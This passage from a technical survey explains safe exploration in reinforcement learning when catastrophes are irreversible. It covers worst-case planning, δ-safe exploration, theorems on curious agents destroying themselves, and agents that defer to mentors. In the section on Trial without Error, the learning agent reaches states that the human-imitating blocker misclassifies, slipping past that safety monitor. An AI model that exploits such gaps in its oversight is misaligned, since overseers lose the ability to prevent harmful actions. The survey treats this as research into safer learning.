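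The worst-case model can be misleading at high discount factors. In the example with no worst case from the section on average reward, discounting makes it worse for the opponent to delay the catastrophe too long. The opponent's best choice is a probability of leaving normal operation of about 0.01 per step at γ = 0.9999, and about 0.001 at γ = 0.999999. As γ approaches 1, this probability falls to zero. In the limiting model, the agent never leaves normal operation and no catastrophe occurs, although the worst-case gain approaches that of certain ruin.

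When a catastrophe is permanent, robust planning under average reward can fail to distinguish between policies. The planner in the worked example has to learn the safe action's hazard as well. However many trials it runs without a catastrophe, the range for each action still includes positive hazards. In the worst case, every action eventually leads to the catastrophe, so every policy has a worst-case gain of −9. More data narrow the ranges, but the policies remain tied unless the planner has some other reason to set the safe action's hazard to exactly zero.

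Comparing worst-case biases breaks the tie in an odd way. If the planner applies the rule of three to each action separately, the action with more clean trials has the lower worst-case hazard. The planner takes the bonus if it has at least 99% as many clean trials of the risky action as of the safe one. With a million clean trials of each, it chooses the risky action because it has no evidence that this action is more dangerous.

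A designer may know that the risky action has every danger of the safe one plus another. Modeling this links the two actions' hazards, so the uncertainty set is no longer sa-rectangular. It may still be s-rectangular, which means the opponent chooses separately for each state but can link the actions available there. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, under average reward, an s-rectangular problem may have no optimal policy, or only optimal policies that change over time.

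They illustrate the second possibility with a version of the Big Match, a game from the 1950s and 1960s. The agent can continue or stop, and the opponent fixes a number p between 0 and 1. Continuing forever earns p per step on average. Stopping fixes the reward for all later steps, at 1 with probability 1 − p and at 0 otherwise. A stationary policy that has any chance of stopping at each step eventually stops, so its long-run average reward is 0 when p = 1. If it never stops, it earns nothing when p = 0. But an agent that tosses a fair coin once, and either stops immediately or never does, earns ½ per step on average whatever p is.

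### Exploring without a way back

Many learning algorithms avoid these difficulties by assuming ergodicity, which in this literature means that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. The agent can then eventually undo every mistake, so the algorithms can favour whatever they have tried least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored them properly.

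"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" proposes that an exploring agent should always be likely to be able to return to its home state. Suppose an operator recalls the agent at a random time. A policy is δ-safe if the agent can then return home with probability at least δ, averaged over its beliefs about the environment. For an agent learning to fly a model helicopter, this could mean staying low enough to land safely whenever it is recalled.

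A simpler definition that only lists safe states and actions fails because an action that is safe to take once may be unsafe to repeat. Requiring only that a way home exist in every possible environment also fails. If a robot climbs down into a valley knowing that either the left or the right path leads out, but not which one, it may pick the wrong path and be trapped.

Averaging probabilities can also hide danger. Suppose a robot's attempts to free itself from sand either always succeed or always fail, and both possibilities are equally likely. Its chance of getting home is 50%. A planner that averages the two models gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of success, so it calculates that the robot will certainly get out if it keeps trying. Moldovan and Abbeel use an example with this structure to show that a planner needs the full set of beliefs.

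Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. This keeps the agent δ-safe but may rule out some safe exploration. The method handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells. In tests that included simulated exploration of Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods, which could get stuck.

In the worked example, suppose home is normal operation and the recall comes after 10,000 steps on average. If ε is one in a million, "always risky" meets a 99% requirement, for the same reason it can meet a discounted limit on the probability of catastrophe.

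When ε is unknown, the agent may never take the first risky step. If it considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, it estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe from that step and refuses it, so it never gathers the evidence that might lower that estimate. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow links between beliefs about different states, so that a robot that has slipped on one sandy slope can learn about the next before driving onto it. Such links help only if the agent can find a harmless situation that resembles the dangerous one.

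### Agents that must try everything

An agent can relax its safety requirement to learn more, but there is a limit to how much it can learn safely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that assume little about their environment, which may be any process with computable probabilities, including one that changes over time or is only partly visible. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available to it.

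"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent almost surely either brings it about or reaches a point after which it can no longer do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper calls an agent that can't destroy itself "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself has lost many other abilities too.

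The proof relies on the agent having to keep trying every sequence of actions. However long it has avoided a sequence, some computable environment fits its whole history and has just made that sequence the best option. To be optimal in that environment, the agent has to test the sequence from time to time. If each test has at least some fixed chance of causing destruction, endless testing makes destruction certain. The theorem assumes that the agent's prospects do not approach the maximum possible reward forever, since an agent in that position would have no reason to keep searching.

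The definition of optimality gives the agent no reason to avoid a permanent catastrophe. It compares the agent's policy with the best one from its current position, and after a permanent catastrophe all policies may be equally bad, in which case even a destroyed agent counts as acting optimally.

The theorem does not specify when the catastrophe will occur, and it could take extremely long. Suppose an agent in the worked example takes the risky action at step t with probability 1/t. It will take that action infinitely often, so it is certain to end in permanent catastrophe. But after a billion steps it has taken the risky action only about 21 times, and the chance that it has reached the catastrophe is about two in 100,000. The result is more worrying for an agent that must test many dangerous actions, or whose tests are much more likely to be fatal.

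The theorem also does not apply if the designer is sure that the world is a two-state MDP with a constant ε, because the agent then has no need to keep testing. Cohen and colleagues chose a broad class of environments because they doubt that a finite, fully observable MDP describes an advanced agent's situation in the real world.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that cannot safely learn from its own mistakes may be able to learn from someone who already knows which actions to avoid. In an early test of this idea, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. After about four hours, a second program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. It prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were simple to recognise. In a more complex case, it made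 catastrophes less frequent but did not eliminate them, partly because the learning agent found situations that the blocking program misclassified. Saunders and his colleagues concluded that their method would require too much human labour to be practical in harder environments.

A person overseeing the worked example for four hours, at one step per second, would see 14,400 steps. Even if the agent took the risky action at every step, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be only 1.4%. The overseer would probably have no catastrophe to learn from, and so has to know in advance that the action is dangerous.

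Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assumes a source of outside knowledge: an advisor who never makes an irreparable mistake and who takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. The agent lets the advisor act when it cannot rule out that its own choice is a trap. For MDPs with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, Kosoy proves a bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, without assuming that the environment is free of traps.

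Cohen and colleagues require less of the adviser and give a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

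In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent's only objective is to avoid catastrophe. Its payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round safely, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. In the worked example, the safe action has a payoff of 1 and the risky one 0.999999, so taking the risky action 1,000 times gives a product of about 0.999. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times.

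In general, any algorithm that can ask a mentor for help provably either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, because an answer about one situation may not help in the next. However, if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary online learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero as the run gets longer. The gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's also falls to zero.

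*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model. The agent acts on its own when a situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. It learns about danger only from the mentor's answers, because nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred. In the paper, the product of payoffs can also stand for the total amount of irreversible damage, which makes the model relevant to harm that builds up gradually.

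The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues is relative to the mentor, so the agent may be no safer than the person it asks. A mentor who has taken the risky action a thousand times has almost certainly seen only bonuses and may recommend it in good faith. Learning of the danger from experience alone would take millions of steps, but a mentor could also know of it from understanding how the catastrophe happens or from reading reports of accidents elsewhere.

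### Misperception in an unchanging world

A black swan is a rare event with very severe consequences. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Hyunin Lee, Chanwoo Park and colleagues (2025) propose that black swans can occur even in an environment that never changes, because people misjudge how likely these events are or how bad they would be. They argue that the common explanation for unexpected disasters, that the world changed, is incomplete.

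In the worked example, ε is the same at the first step and at the millionth, so a monitor that watches for changes in the environment would never raise an alarm. An operator who assumes that the catastrophe cannot happen because it has not happened yet would still be surprised by it. This is a different mistake from that of an operator who knows the evidence is thin and takes a calculated risk.

Lee, Park and their co-authors offer formal definitions that they hope will lead to algorithms that correct human misperception. They hypothesize that misperception alone can produce black swans, but leave open what share of real disasters it explains. Many accidents may involve both misperception and a changing environment, as when a company misjudges a hazard that is also growing.

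For a risk-neutral planner who discounts, misjudging the probability ε has the same effect as misjudging the loss D, because only their product εD enters the condition for the safe action. If the planner underestimates either one by a factor of ten, the horizon at which the safe action appears optimal becomes about ten times as long. Errors in ε are often harder to correct, because testing a belief about ε takes millions of trials, while an engineer can often estimate D without any by working out what the catastrophe would destroy.
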